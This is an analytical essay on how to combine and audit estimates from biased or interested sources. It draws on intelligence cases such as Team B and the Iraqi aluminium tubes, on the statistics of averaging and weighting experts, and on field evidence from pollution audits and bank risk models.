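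Team B also expected the Soviets to have about twice as many Backfire medium-range bombers by 1984 as they actually had. Its claims about Soviet air defences never had a comparable test, because no American bombers tried to get through them.

The Senate committee had praised the technical panels, where the two sides listened to each other and the outsiders contributed constructively. It did not try to judge which side was right. The estimate of accuracy got worse after this well-conducted exchange, so good procedure does not guarantee a good estimate when neither side has the decisive measurement.

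Finding a flaw in a method does not show which way its next estimate will err, and Team B guessed wrong about missile accuracy. Its defenders still have some good arguments. The agencies overestimated Soviet ICBMs before 1961, then forecast too few for much of the 1960s, and by 1970 the Soviets had 1,254. The panel was also right to warn against mirror-imaging, which had misled analysts in the 1950s. According to an editorial note to the 2025 reprint of the U.S. Department of State document, the exercise changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The Senate committee agreed that outside reviews were legitimate and that the NIEs needed improvement.

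The dispute over Soviet objectives is still open. *Team B*, an online encyclopaedia article, quotes a defender who says that Russian sources have shown the panel to be right on every key issue. But Podvig reports that senior Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War strongly supported the view that the Soviet Union had not sought the ability to strike first and win, though he adds that their testimony needs corroboration. The officers had a reputation to protect, but the accuracy figures in the technical records fit their account better than Team B's.

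### Expertise outvoted: the aluminium tubes, 2002

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy a large quantity of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The Energy Department, which had the government's main expertise on nuclear technology, thought they were more likely casings for 81-millimetre rockets.

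Specialists at the Department of Energy argued that the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge. Tests at the department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but each would do only a quarter or a fifth of the work of a design that Iraq had built before the Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country with a secret programme had ever run. The CIA, however, inferred from the size of the order that Iraq was planning an enormous plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group.

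The tubes also had the same dimensions and were made of the same alloy as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996.

The CIA sought other opinions on the tubes. According to a book passage in National Review, the agency brought together experienced centrifuge builders from Oak Ridge, who judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. The CIA also relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists on conventional weapons, who thought the tubes were very unlikely to be rocket casings. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, even though the Department of Energy had circulated those dimensions in August 2001.

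When the agencies met to agree a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) in October 2002, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite imagery both sided with the CIA on the tubes, although neither specialised in centrifuges or rockets. According to the NIE, as quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, "most agencies" believed that Iraq's pursuit of the tubes was compelling evidence of a renewed enrichment programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it accepted the judgement of Energy's experts.

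The number of agencies on each side was a poor summary of the evidence, because the State Department sided with Energy without adding a technical judgement of its own, as did the agencies that followed the CIA on the other side. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the process had let weak evidence dominate strong evidence.

The Energy Department weakened its dissent over the tubes by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It drew that conclusion from other purchases and a report about uranium from Africa that later turned out to be based on forged documents. Only the State Department dissented from the broader conclusion. A policymaker could therefore read the argument over the tubes as a technical detail, although the tubes were the majority's main evidence.

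After the 2003 invasion, investigators in Iraq concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes and found no evidence that Iraq had intended them for centrifuges. They noted one unresolved detail, that Iraq had been accepting lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while it tried to buy better ones abroad.

The presidential commission that reported on the failure in 2005 mainly blamed poor analysis. It found that the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes had been reasonable at first, but had hardened until analysts took contrary evidence as a sign of deception. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. In September 2002, shortly before the agencies voted, the CIA also turned down an officer's suggestion that it obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because it had already decided that the tubes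 were for centrifuges. Obtaining them would have been the easiest way to test the estimate.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgement. This is stronger evidence against direct orders than against subtler influence. Rovner distinguishes leaders who intervene to change a conclusion from those who tacitly signal which answer they want, and an analyst may not notice such a signal. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that before the war his department had not wanted to say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, but he also denied that anyone had pressed the department.

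### Conditions for a useful second opinion

Three failures can show how a check can fail, but not how often a better one would succeed, so the practical advice drawn from them rests on logic and judgement as well as evidence.

The best-supported advice is not to bargain over a number. The Saigon cables record the ceiling and the reasons for it, and a figure agreed under a ceiling is uninformative whatever anyone's motives. If two agencies cannot agree, the estimate can include both figures and show which categories account for the gap. Helms had a practical reason to want one number, since a president given two may choose the more convenient one, but that president can at least see that he is choosing between them.

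The evidence for choosing reviewers by competence is more mixed. The Energy Department's specialists were right about the tubes, but the Army's were wrong in their own field, so reviewers should be chosen for having worked on the particular question. Even expertise could not make up for the lack of data on Soviet missile accuracy. The advice not to choose reviewers for a known conclusion rests mainly on an argument from probability. The Senate committee sensibly recommended broadly representative panels, but nobody ran a balanced panel in 1976 for comparison.

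The case for fixing the question and the scoring beforehand also rests mostly on judgement, because none of these reviews fully did so, but there is evidence of what happens otherwise. In Vietnam, a change of categories made the enemy appear to be shrinking. In January 2003, CIA contractors spun the Iraqi tubes to test whether they were strong enough for centrifuges, and the first results suggested that they were not. The CIA objected to the method, the contractors issued a correction that favoured the CIA's view, and the Department of Energy rejected the correction. The losing side would have found the result harder to dismiss if both sides had agreed in advance on the speed, the equipment and what would count as a failure.

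Recording disagreement can preserve a correct minority view, as it did in 2002 and in the Army and Navy's footnotes on Soviet missiles, but these cases give no sign that it makes leaders act on that view. The Senate committee wanted dissenters to set out their assumptions, evidence and reasoning. This seems right, because it gives readers claims they can have checked, such as that the tubes have the same dimensions as a known rocket, whereas readers told only that "most agencies" agree can do little more than count them. When nobody can check the reasons in time, the dissenters' past accuracy on similar questions would be a better guide than their number, if it has been recorded.

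## When does combining estimates remove bias?

An official who has several conflicting estimates and cannot check the reasons behind them may average them. Averaging reduces noise, but it removes bias only to the extent that the estimators' biases point in opposite directions. People who work for the same organisation, use the same data and want the same answer are more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

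### What averaging does to an error

Suppose five teams at a company each estimate how many vehicles its new factory can build in a month. The true figure is 100. Each team's estimate is 20 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The teams' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so when one team's estimate is higher than usual, the others' tend to be too, perhaps because they all used the same supplier's figures.

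Each team's error is the common bias, *b*, plus that team's own deviation. Averaging *n* errors leaves *b* unchanged, as it does when one team repeats a test. The variance of the sum of the deviations is the sum of their variances plus the covariance of every pair. There are *n* variances of σ², and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² if each pair counts once in each order, where ρ is the correlation. Dividing by n² gives:

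variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The variance of the five teams' average is 100 × (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 60. Adding the squared bias gives a mean squared error of 20² + 60 = 460, so the root mean squared error is about 21.4 vehicles. A single team's is 22.4, so adding four teams reduces the typical error by about one vehicle. An unlimited number of similar teams would only reduce it to 21.2.

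The teams' estimates share both the bias and the correlated part of the noise. The bias is the same every time, so a record of past estimates can reveal it, but the correlated noise changes unpredictably from one occasion to the next. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of each team's variance comes from something that affects all five teams, and averaging reduces only the other half. In the extreme case, two instruments have the same flaw, as the Mark 14 torpedo's depth control and depth recorder did, and a second reading adds nothing.

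### How many independent estimates a panel is worth

A panel's effective number is the number of independent estimates whose mean would have the same variance as the panel's. The variance of the mean of *m* independent estimates is σ²/m. Setting that equal to the formula above gives:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Estimates in the panel | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
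|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, treated dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. If the teams' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding a sixth team raises the effective number of independent teams from 1.67 to 1.71. Even weak correlations reduce the value of large panels. Forty forecasters of AI progress whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth between four and five independent ones.

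The effective number applies only to the noise. Even if the five teams' random errors were completely independent, the mean of their estimates would still be 20 too high on average, with a typical error of 20.5.

Estimators can also lose their independence, as happened in early measurements of the electron's g-factor, a number that describes its magnetism. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that in 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas expected a value of 1 and measured 1.02. The correct value is roughly 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported between 1.1 and 1.4. Averaging the two groups' results would have given about 1.6 before Barnett heard the news and about 1.1 afterwards, so the average moved further from the correct value even though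 the groups agreed more closely.

Estimators can guard against this by hiding the answer from themselves. A group led by the physicist William Fairbank measured electric charges on small niobium spheres and found values close to one-third of an electron's charge, as expected if they had detected free quarks. To test whether their expectations had influenced the calculations, they added a random number to the raw data and removed it only after finishing them. The charges came out at 0.19 and 0.25, which matched no major theory. Organisations can seldom hide this much from their staff, but they can at least collect each team's estimate before anyone sees the others'.

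### Adding an unbiased outsider

Now suppose an unbiased outside engineer also estimates the factory's output, with errors independent of the teams'. The engineer knows the factory less well than the teams do, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 20. Because the estimate has no bias, its typical error is also 20, slightly less than the 21.4 for the five teams' combined estimate.

A weighted mix of the two does better than either. If the teams' mean gets a weight of *w* and the outsider gets the rest, then

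mean squared error = w² × 460 + (1 − w)² × 400

There is no cross term, because the outsider's error averages zero and is unrelated to the teams'. The mean squared error is smallest when w = 400 ÷ (460 + 400), or about 0.47. It is then about 214, and the typical error is 14.6. This mix is still 9.3 too high on average, because it keeps some of the teams' bias in return for less of the outsider's noise.

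The official needs to know roughly how large the bias is to calculate these weights. But anyone who also knew its direction could subtract it. The mix is most useful to someone who has some idea of how far off the teams' estimates could be but does not know in which direction.

Small mistakes in the weights matter little, since giving each side half the weight leaves the error at about 14.7. Weighting all six estimates equally, as a meeting does when everyone has one vote, is a bigger mistake. The five teams then get five-sixths of the weight, and the error is 18.2.

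The outsider's value depends on not sharing the teams' bias. Suppose the outsider uses the company's own figures for how fast the machines run, and so is also 20 too high on average. The outsider's typical error is then 28.3, and even the best weights only reduce the typical error from 21.4 for the teams alone to 21.3. An official who still believes the outsider is unbiased, and keeps the weight of 0.47 on the teams, gets an error of 23.0, which is worse than using the teams' estimate alone.

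### Subtracting a bias instead of diluting it

If the teams have made similar estimates before, the official can compare them with what the factories later built. The average gap is an estimate of the bias, and the official can subtract it from the next forecast. If nobody knows what those factories built, the official can compare the teams' old estimates with the unbiased outsider's instead, though the outsider's noise makes each comparison less informative.

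| Past cases compared | Error after correction, using the true output | Error after correction, using the outsider's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| 25 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Each figure is the sum of the variance of 60 that remains in the teams' current mean and the variance of the estimated bias. With *k* past cases, the variance of the estimated bias is 60/k when the truth is known and 460/k when only the outsider's estimates are known. Correcting for bias using one comparison with the outsider is worse than not correcting at all, but using three does about as well as the best mix, and using ten does much better. A noisy but unbiased outsider is therefore often more useful for checking many old estimates than for providing an additional estimate in a new case.

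Subtracting the average past bias from a new estimate assumes that the bias stays the same. If the bias averages 20 but varies between factories with a standard deviation of 15, the corrected estimate still has an error of 17.7 even after ten comparisons with the truth. Teams may also inflate their figures further to offset the correction, so the correction works best on teams that are sincerely optimistic and don't know about it. Past errors on ordinary factories may also be a poor guide to the bias for a new kind of factory, where the teams have more at stake.

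### Mean or median

Suppose the five teams report 112, 118, 121, 124 and 190, and the last figure contains an arithmetical slip. The mean is 133 and the median, the middle value, is 121. The slip barely affects the median, but the median is still about 20 too high because all the estimates share that bias.

The median is less precise than the mean when there are no wild values. With many independent, normally distributed errors, its variance is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so the median of 100 estimates is about as precise as the mean of 64. But wild values are common in practice. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 scientific measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that large disagreements were far more frequent than under a normal distribution, and often about as frequent as under a Cauchy distribution. A Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the average of a thousand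 results is no more precise than a single result. Its variance does not exist, so the formula for the variance of the mean does not apply. The median still becomes more precise as results accumulate.

The median also limits what one dishonest member of a panel can do. In a panel of five, a member who adds 50 to their own estimate raises the mean by 10, but can move the median only as far as the next estimate above or below it. The median gives this protection only when the biased members are a minority. With five biased teams and one unbiased outsider, the mean of all six estimates is 16.7 too high on average, and the median is even higher because it is less affected by how far the outsider's estimate is from the rest.

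### Why stated precision misleads

The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so an estimator who reports half the standard deviation gets four times the weight. This is the best choice when the estimates are unbiased and independent and their reported errors are correct. In the factory example, each team reports a standard deviation of 10 and the outsider reports 20. All six figures are accurate, but they measure only noise. The method gives the teams 95 per cent of the weight and produces an error of 20.4, which is worse than using the outsider's estimate alone.

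The teams' reports leave out the bias because the teams do not know about it. Scientists do the same even when their budgets do not depend on the answer. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined past measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light, and found that physicists had consistently reported too little uncertainty. It measured this with a "surprise index", which *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. The index should be about 2 per cent if the errors are normally distributed and the reported uncertainty is right, but for the physical constants it was between about 10 and 40 per cent.

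In Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of the speed of light, results cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. According to CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft review for the US climate research programme, the error bar on the recommended value excluded today's figure for about 25 years. The bar covered one standard deviation, so it should miss about a third of the time, and a single miss would mean little. But physicists kept recommending values that missed throughout those years, even though a recommended value is supposed to allow for every known source of error.

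Jeng describes one exception, an electrical ratio that should equal 1 if every calibration is correct. Given the error bars, the chance of the results being as close to 1 as they were was only 1 in 200. The physicists knew what they were supposed to find, and probably stopped looking for errors once they had found it.

Bailey later measured how often two results for the same quantity disagree by more than a given multiple of their combined reported uncertainty.

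| Type of measurement | Disagree by more than 2 | Disagree by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental constants | 22 per cent | 7.8 per cent |
| Laboratories given the same thing to measure | 35 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Medical research | 18 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Expected from normal errors, correctly reported | 4.6 per cent | 0.00006 per cent |

The laboratories in the second row did not know the expected value or one another's results. Having no result to conform to may be part of why they disagreed so much. Bailey also found that physics results published close together in time agree more than those published far apart, which is another sign that physicists' errors are not independent.

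Some people report their uncertainty well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give the example of weather forecasters, who make many similar forecasts and quickly learn whether they were right. Few estimators of military or industrial capability get such feedback. When they don't, a reader can widen their stated ranges. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a model in which the chance of an error beyond two stated standard deviations is not 5 per cent but about 25 per cent for physical measurements and almost 50 per cent for projections of population and energy use. Widening every range by the same factor corrects the overall confidence but leaves each estimate's relative weight unchanged. To change the weights, the official needs evidence about each estimator.

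### Weights from questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the Classical Model to collect that evidence. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. The experts answer the question of interest and also a set of calibration questions from their field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each quantity, they typically give three figures, which they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.

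The method then scores the experts on statistical accuracy and informativeness. An expert's 90 per cent ranges should miss the truth about once in ten questions. If they miss four times in ten, the analyst calculates that an expert whose ranges were right would miss at least that often only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the expert gets a low accuracy score. An expert whose middle figure is too high on all ten questions also scores badly, since that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The method multiplies the two scores to obtain each expert's weight, and can give zero weight to experts whose accuracy is too low.

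The Classical Model can detect a consistent bias, but it gives the biased expert little or no weight instead of correcting the estimate. If the five factory teams scored close to zero, the official would rely on the outsider and have an error of 20. Subtracting the teams' known bias would have reduced the error to 7.7. If every expert on a panel is biased in the same direction, the weights still have to add up to one, so the combined estimate keeps the bias. The official could at least see from the low scores that the experts' estimates were unreliable.

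Calibration questions may also miss bias in estimators who have a stake in the result, because usually no money depends on the answers. An engineer may answer ten questions about old factories honestly, earn a high weight, and then exaggerate the output of one the company wants to build. Estimates the engineer made in the past, when a budget depended on them, are a better test.

The main dispute about the method is whether its performance weights do better than equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015 and found that performance weights did better in 32. But this was an in-sample comparison, which favours performance weights because it uses the same questions to set the weights and judge the result.

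A fairer comparison would test the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Ideally these would be the questions of real interest, but their true answers seldom become known. Researchers therefore set the weights on some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen published the most thorough critique of Cooke's method in 2008, but he had few studies to work with and his results were inconclusive. Later work with more data has mostly favoured performance weights. Cooke is an author of some of it and has an obvious interest in the result, but other researchers have also found that equal weights do worse.

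Supporters of equal weights can reply that a dozen questions measure anyone's ability only roughly, and that good calibration questions take time to write. The factory example partly supports them, because equal weights for the teams and the outsider were almost as good as the best weights. The case for testing the experts is stronger than the case for any particular set of weights. *Expert Elicitation*, a companion review of the same 33 studies, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. An official who commits to equal weights in advance will usually not test the experts, and so will not learn whether they are accurate.

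### Pooling probabilities

Estimates of capability are often probabilities, such as the chance that a rival has a working missile. Averaging probabilities can make a panel too cautious. Suppose three analysts all start from even odds, and each then sees a different piece of evidence that raises their probability to 70 per cent. Odds of 70 to 30 mean that each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by 7/3. If the three pieces are independent, someone who had seen them all would multiply the odds three times:

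combined odds = 1 × (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a probability of about 93 per cent

If all three analysts had read the same report, the right answer would still be 70 per cent. The average is 70 per cent whether the analysts had one piece of evidence or three. Clemen's 1987 paper *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts who share part of their evidence. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports that the combined estimate is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources.

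Extremising means pushing a pooled probability away from 50 per cent. One method is to raise the pooled odds to a power. A power of 1 leaves the 70 per cent unchanged, a power of 2 gives 84 per cent, and a power of 3 gives the 93 per cent that is right for three analysts with separate evidence. The panel's past accuracy is the best guide to the power, because the overlap in the analysts' evidence is hard to measure.

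The adjustment should push the combined estimate away from the analysts' starting probability, which may not be 50 per cent. If they all began at 10 per cent and separate evidence raised each of them to 30 per cent, the combined probability is about 86 per cent. Pushing 30 per cent towards zero because it is below 50 would move it in the wrong direction.

Extremising is appropriate when the analysts are well calibrated and have different evidence. It does harm when they are already overconfident, like the national security officials in Friedman's survey. It also magnifies bias. If three analysts have no evidence, but each raises an honest 50 per cent to 60 because their employer would like it, raising the odds to the power of 3 produces a combined estimate of 77 per cent. Treating the agencies that sided with the CIA on Iraq's aluminium tubes as independent sources would likewise have raised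 confidence without adding information.

### Consulting two experts with a stake

So far we have assumed that each estimator's bias is fixed. But an expert who chooses what to say will also consider what the other experts are likely to say. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the cheap-talk model to a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth exactly, and the second hears what the first says. As in the one-expert model, the decision maker knows each expert's stake, and lying carries no penalty.

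Krishna and Morgan found that consulting two experts is never better than consulting one if both want the decision maker to err in the same direction. The second expert has no reason to expose an exaggeration that suits them too. Averaging the estimates of five biased teams still gave a small improvement because it reduced the noise in those estimates, whereas these experts have no noise to reduce.

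When two experts want the estimate to err in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. For example, suppose capability lies between 0 and 1, a programme head wants the minister's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth, and a critic wants it 0.1 below. The minister can accept the head's claim unless the critic proposes a figure at least 0.2 lower, and then accept the critic's figure instead.

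Suppose the true value is 0.5, the head wants 0.6 and the critic wants 0.4. If the head honestly says 0.5, the critic can only propose 0.3 or less, which is no closer to 0.4, so the critic gains nothing by objecting. If the head says 0.6, the critic can propose 0.4, which is worse for the head than the 0.5 that an honest claim would have produced. The head knows this and therefore says 0.5.

The rule fails near the bottom of the scale. If the truth is 0 and the head claims 0.1, the critic would have to propose a capability below zero, which the minister could not believe. Krishna and Morgan proved that two experts consulted in turn never reveal everything they know. They also found that a longer debate, in which the first expert can rebut the second, may lead to full disclosure.

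These assumptions rarely hold in full. The American armed services had opposing interests in the estimate of the Soviet missile force, but none of them knew its actual size. A critic who is uncertain may object to a true claim or miss a false one, and two experts who deal with each other every year may agree not to object. A decision maker who does not know what the experts want cannot design such a rule. The practical lesson is to let each side challenge the other's specific claims, because the benefit comes from an exaggerator's fear of exposure, not from averaging their figures.

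### Splitting the difference

The midpoint between two opposing advocates' estimates is unbiased only if their biases are equal as well as opposite. If one advocate's estimates are 30 too high on average and the other's are 10 too low, the midpoint is 10 too high on average. Even when advocates have opposing interests, the truth may lie outside the range between their claims. In June 1961, the US Air Force forecast more Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1963 than the Army and Navy did, but both forecasts were above the later count of 91. The midpoint between them, about 350, was nearly four times that count.

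Advocates who know that an official will split the difference also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the programme head wants an estimate 0.1 above the truth and the critic wants one 0.1 below it. Each must name a figure between 0 and 1, and the official will take the midpoint. If both know that the truth is 0.8, the head names 1, and the critic names 0.4 to bring the midpoint down to the 0.7 the critic wants. The head cannot offset this because 1 is the highest figure allowed. If the truth were 0.2, the critic would name 0, the head would name 0.6, and the official would settle on the 0.3 the head wants.

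The official's error in these examples is only 0.1, no larger than the error from letting one of the advocates decide. But this error always pulls the estimate towards the middle of the permitted range, making strong capabilities look weaker and weak ones look stronger. Whoever sets the highest and lowest figures that the advocates may name can therefore influence the answer without making an estimate.

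## Which audit rules make self-reports more accurate?

Officials can average estimates or subtract a past bias from them. Regulators can often also change how people produce the estimates, by deciding who picks the auditor, who pays and whether anyone repeats the measurement. The best evidence on such rules comes from factory pollution, bank lending, government budgets and instrument calibration. The effect is clearest for factory pollution, because that is the only area where researchers assigned the rules at random.

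### Auditors chosen by the factory

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who measures its emissions in three seasons and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and a false report could cost an auditor its licence.

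Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different set of rules with the regulator's help. From 473 plants in two industrial regions, they chose 233 at random to follow new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy. The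 auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' readings at the same plants. The table gives the share of readings above the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates for all pollutants combined.

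| Rules | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 15.5 per cent | 44.3 per cent |
| New rules | 33.1 per cent | 38.5 per cent |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

Emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading would differ from one taken ten days later, but this variation would not make readings cluster just under the limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19 per cent were in that range in the repeat readings. Auditors also failed to report very low emissions at some plants, probably because inventing an unremarkable figure was cheaper than taking a measurement.

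Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second), and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. Differences in honesty between auditors therefore cannot explain much of the result.

About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been less likely to file, which could bias the results. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the audits to resemble the full sample, the estimated fall in false reports was 19 percentage points instead of 23. The new rules did not end false reporting, since audit readings still clustered under the limit more than the repeat readings did.

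Accurate reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the effect on air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit, since it seldom closed a plant that was slightly over but often acted against one at ten times the limit. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contribute a lot to it. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

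### Which part of the package worked?

The trial could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and the bonus, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The researchers judged their sample too small to test each part separately. They also expected some parts to fail on their own. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with occasional repeat readings. If the regulator assigned auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of the work, auditors would still skip measurements.

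Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This is some evidence that the bonus caused the jump, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

The bonus cannot have been the only cause. The gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500 rupees, but the researchers estimated that an auditor who had not been taking any measurements would spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly, so one who cared only about the bonus would have kept inventing figures. Reports were also more accurate from the first season, a year before the bonus began, so auditors probably feared losing future work or their licence because of the repeat readings.

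Duflo and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was fairly high. Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is evidence that who pays an agency affects its ratings, although the two agencies may differ in other ways too.

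The package cost roughly $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that two years may have been too short for the colleges that repeated the readings to start colluding with the auditors.

India has since adopted one of the rules nationally, in regulations issued in August 2025 that assign projects to registered auditors at random, according to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critical essay on the student-edited law blog Law and Other Things. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, provided the officer gives written reasons and a senior official approves. The essay objects that this makes the audit merely advisory. In Gujarat, repeat readings were used only to test the auditor on a random sample, and they worked because the auditor did not know which readings the colleges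 would repeat.

### Banks that model their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to work out how much capital they needed. A central input was the bank's estimate of the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold.

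Regulators did check these models. A German bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor examined the model before approving it. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million to test how well this worked. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had applied to use their own models, and those 45 banks made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose estimated risk determined its required capital and others whose estimated risk did not.

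The most convincing comparison uses firms that borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because a German firm that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. Yet banks reported a default risk 22 to 29 per cent lower for loans in approved portfolios, where the estimate determined their required capital. For a borrower of typical risk, that reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

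This is close to the ideal test of whether a bank's stake in an estimate biases it, which would keep the borrower and the year the same and change only the stake. The portfolios were not chosen at random, but supervisors tended to approve the banks' best-tested models first, which should have made the approved models more accurate.

The estimates were too low in absolute terms as well. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates instead of the banks' figures would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. They describe the calculation as rough, and the period it covers includes a recession. But the models underestimated defaults in every year up to 2012, including during the recovery.

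The banks charged higher interest on the loans in the approved portfolios, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than the models implied. The researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayment records and firms' accounts, and Behn and colleagues acknowledged in a 2015 draft that a bank with little competition could also charge more. The rates alone therefore do not establish what the banks knew. But the banks' risk estimates were lowest where a low estimate benefited the bank most, such as at banks short of capital, and competition does not easily explain that.

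There was no sign of crude falsification, since the bank's estimate for a borrower did not fall when an existing loan moved to the new system. The largest underestimates were for loans made after the change. The researchers think the models became less reliable once capital depended on them. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. For example, loan officers could stop recording unfavourable impressions that would raise a borrower's estimated risk.

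A supervisor who watches a single bank would struggle to detect errors of this size. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers and reports a default risk of 0.38 per cent when the true risk is 0.49 per cent. It predicts 3.8 defaults a year, and on average 4.9 happen. But the yearly number has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so one bad year doesn't show that the bank understated its risk. The cumulative gap would take about 16 years to reach two standard deviations, or longer because defaults cluster in recessions. Researchers with the records of many banks could see the pattern much sooner.

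### The same loan, rated by several banks

Supervisors can get an answer sooner by comparing banks' estimates for the same borrower. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and regulators collect each bank's estimate of the loan's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of fifteen large banks for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate.

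Some of the disagreement between banks was systematic. One bank's risk estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median, and another's were 69 per cent above it. Banks with less capital relative to their risk tended to report lower risk, with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point less on the main capital ratio.

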